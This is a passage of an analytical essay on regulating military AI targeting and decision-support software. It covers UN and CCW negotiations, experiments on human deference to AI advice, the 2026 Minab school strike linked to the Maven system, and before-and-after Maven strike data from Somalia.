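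Some of the reasons for regulating autonomous weapons also apply to recommendation software. A rule limited to autonomous weapons might encourage a military to add a person who approves everything, so that the weapon no longer counts as autonomous. Negotiators could reduce that risk by defining human intervention as an informed judgment about each target. But extending the treaty to all targeting software would cover a much larger and more varied set of tools, making agreement harder to reach. Human Rights Watch treats the two issues separately and wants a separate binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

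Even the narrower subject of autonomous weapons has proved difficult. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their joint call for binding rules in August 2026. The convention's expert group was then finishing three years of work under a Dutch chair. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the draft elements for reflecting areas where states had come to agree.

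The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker at a later preparatory meeting described the result as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning states had not agreed whether it would be binding. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries backed the text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

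The next decision was up to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as sponsors of a proposal to start negotiations. The convention decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the proposal shrank. Early in the week, a clear majority backed talks on a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the proposal's operative parts were all in square brackets, which meant states had not agreed on them. Supporters then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions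 and restrictions", to which Russia reportedly objected. By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But the Associated Press reported the same outcome, with a target date of 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see it less favorably. The less hopeful view seems better supported, because Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding text in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, though the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away.

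The campaign has continued since the conference. On 3 December the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a call for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would not cover the software Viveros Álvarez wrote about, so a military could still use a program to list people as targets and have an officer approve each name.

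### The General Assembly's work on military AI

The UN General Assembly has a separate process that does cover AI DSS, and no single state can block a decision there. South Korea and the Netherlands have led a resolution on military AI each year since 2024. Resolution 80/58, which the Assembly passed on 1 December 2025, set up three days of informal exchanges. The UN records the vote as 167 to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against the 2025 one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's objection that the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

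The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened them to companies, academics and campaign groups as well as states. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first such gathering under the UN. They partly answer Viveros Álvarez's complaint that recommendation software gets little attention. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the participants largely agreed only that more consultations would be useful.

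Inconsistent terminology is another obstacle. Klare describes Maven as an automatic targeting system and reserves "decision-support" for software that suggests courses of action to commanders. Human Rights Watch puts target recommendation and courses of action in the same category. A rule on "decision support" could therefore exclude software that produces target lists unless its drafters specified which software they meant.

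The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a third resolution on 30 October 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that 171 states supported it and that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The committee sends its texts to the full Assembly for a final vote. Assembly resolutions of this kind can keep the subject on the agenda, but they do not bind states, so even a large majority cannot make a military change how it reviews targets.

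In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the June exchanges could lead to a permanent forum that brings together the scattered initiatives on military AI, but expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult. The UN's disarmament research institute has meanwhile started its own forum. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the institute's new centre on AI and security has funding from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States and Russia. Those two governments seem more willing to fund discussion than to accept rules, and the guidelines the institute is preparing for industry are voluntary.

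## What experiments and recent wars show about human review and civilian harm

Viveros Álvarez and the defenders of AI DSS disagree about whether reviewers catch a system's errors and whether AI support leads to more or fewer civilian deaths. Researchers have tested human review in experiments, and it has since failed disastrously in one case during the Iran war. Evidence on overall civilian deaths is much scarcer, and the only notable before-and-after comparison comes from US strikes in Somalia.

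### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), published the same day as Viveros Álvarez's post, reported two experiments on a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in succession, each for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, but participants did not know its opinion was random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

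In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, little better than chance.

Participants were more likely to change their minds if they had been wrong or had felt less sure. If initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot went on to disagree, the published figures imply that participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when it disagreed. They kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, but this is still a poor result for a safeguard.

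Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference to these decisions. The second experiment varied how humanlike a virtual robot seemed, and participants trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one. When the robot disagreed with them, participants again reversed their decisions most of the time. A targeting program without a face might get slightly less deference, but the humanlike design probably does not explain most of the deference.

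Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not model how militaries identify targets. Its most important limitation is that participants had nothing to check the robot's opinion against, because the symbol had disappeared. They were in a similar position to an officer who sees only a score on a screen, not an analyst who still has the satellite images.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from a nine-country survey of 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst.

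The cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public, whether one uses the rates in the paper's text (6.5% and 11.6%) or those in its tables (14% and 23%). The paper does not explain why the two sets of rates differ. A more useful figure is the probability of switching to the wrong answer in the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, which the paper's statistical model estimates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

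Cadets also paid attention to how the advice was described. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But such trust is justified only if the description is accurate, and in the experiment the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. An army that oversells its software could mislead well-trained officers in particular.

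The paper's other main finding is that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, doing so in about 44% and 45% of judgments. This looks doubtful, because most of the cadets' "rejections" probably came from cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The 516 cadet judgments seem to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice, although cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice.

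It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from their training. They knew more about AI to begin with, and they were better at the task. The public got only 52% right during practice, close to guessing. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for AI knowledge and skill at the task, but they accept that they cannot prove training caused it.

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their headline figures measure different things. In the first drone experiment, participants changed 58.3% of the answers the adviser disagreed with. The switching rates for cadets and civilians cover all rounds with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed. On that measure, participants in the drone experiment changed about 30% of their answers, compared with 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in the other study's tables.

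Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how much participants could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, all the identifying features were at least partly visible, and participants had a guide to compare them with. Drone participants had to rely on their memory of a view lasting less than a second. Time pressure does not explain the gap, because the drone participants deferred more even though they could deliberate for as long as they liked. The drone task also stressed that mistakes could kill children, which may have made unsure participants more eager for a second opinion. Training may also account for some of the difference, but it cannot help a reviewer who has no evidence to look at.

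Both experiments may understate how much people defer to software in real targeting, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A reviewer of Lavender's output, by contrast, started with a name the machine had already marked. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm, though such errors may have mattered in Iran.

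### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged at least one target every 86 seconds.

That morning, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the attack published by Just Security, says the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents to collect them. A second missile then hit the prayer room. According to this early account, three missiles struck the compound, but later accounts mention two or "at least two".

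The death toll also varies by source, though most of the dead were children in every count. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, give the same minimum and say the dead included 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

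The school building had once been part of an adjoining naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, and the school gained public entrances and a painted sports field. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command reportedly created the strike coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images.

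One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

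The error could also have been caught before the war. Three sources told CNN, as The New Arab reports, that for the sake of "expediency" officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts with this warning. There was also an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

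### People or software

Albergotti (March 2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts. The base would have been on a list of fixed targets that the military compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have rechecked it in the last day or two before the strike, and could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images if anything had seemed odd. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

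Bloomberg's September investigation, relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

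These accounts are compatible about how the error began. People failed to update a database, and the software then passed on the old entry or at least did not flag it. Just Security raises the possibility that a tool such as Maven "laundered" the error by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. Outdated information can also lead to a mistaken strike without AI, as when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map. The school might well have been on the target list in 2026 even without Maven.

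The reports are harder to reconcile on what the reviewers did. If staff trusted Maven to raise an alarm and took the absence of one as reassurance, that was a kind of automation bias the experiments did not test. But if the platform warned them that the intelligence was old and they carried on to save time, the cause was time pressure rather than trust in the machine. Both could be true of different people or different tools. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's, so over-reliance on AI probably contributed, but how much it mattered relative to the other causes is still unknown.

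According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Even a good reviewer with more time would have needed newer information than the database contained, and the civilian harm team might have looked for it.

The Pentagon's findings could resolve some of this, but it had not published them by late September. It opened an investigation in March. On 13 July, members of Congress called on it to release the findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. Central Command's Admiral Cooper has testified only that the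 incident "correlated" with a US attack.

Minab fits Viveros Álvarez's warning that old data can miss the circumstances at the moment of attack, and her claims that speed and weak checking let errors through. It does not fit her concern about hallucination, because the school's false label came from a database entry that had once been correct, and there is no published account of a model inventing it. Maven did include Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and reports differ on whether it suggested targets or mainly summarised documents. No program inferred anything from the victims' contacts or biometrics.

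The case also cannot show how often the targeting process went wrong, because nobody outside the military knows how many other mistakes there were. Even if the school had been the only mistaken target among 13,000, an error rate below 0.01%, at least 150 people would still have died. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up, which is close to Viveros Álvarez's argument from volume.

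### What changed in Maven afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, citing Bloomberg, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

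These changes support part of the case for AI. A program that compares thousands of database entries with public maps and recent images could find more schools than a small team could. It is fair to ask why the military did not have such a check before it struck 1,000 targets in a day.

The new checks have two weaknesses. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so another program or a later analyst may find the same wrong entry. Staff may also trust a lack of warnings more now that they know the software looks for problems.

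### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a November 2026 analysis for Airwars, attempts a broader comparison. It compares alleged US strikes in the two years before the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at an air base in Somalia, in December 2017, with those in the two years after. The Intercept also published the analysis, under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

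The first three rows below give figures that Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) takes from the Intercept article. The last row is derived from them.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
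| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Viveros Álvarez would expect this pattern if AI made targets easier to find. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is weaker evidence because it rests on about nine such strikes in the first period and a little over thirty in the second, and could easily be due to chance.

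But US policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without Maven.

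The military does not disclose which strikes used AI, so the analysis can't compare strikes with and without it. The Intercept article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample. The counts also seem to include weaker claims than Airwars normally accepts. The standing estimate in Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* is 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only reports that are confirmed or that Airwars rates as fair. The November analysis counts at least 104 in four years.

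The Somalia figures therefore do not show that Maven caused more deaths. Shabibi is right that they are no evidence that it reduced harm either, but such a crude comparison could easily miss a reduction. The early software also differed greatly from the platform the military used in Iran. According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%.

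Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, says he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but people misjudged who was in it. Without Maven, the three men might well have gone unnoticed.
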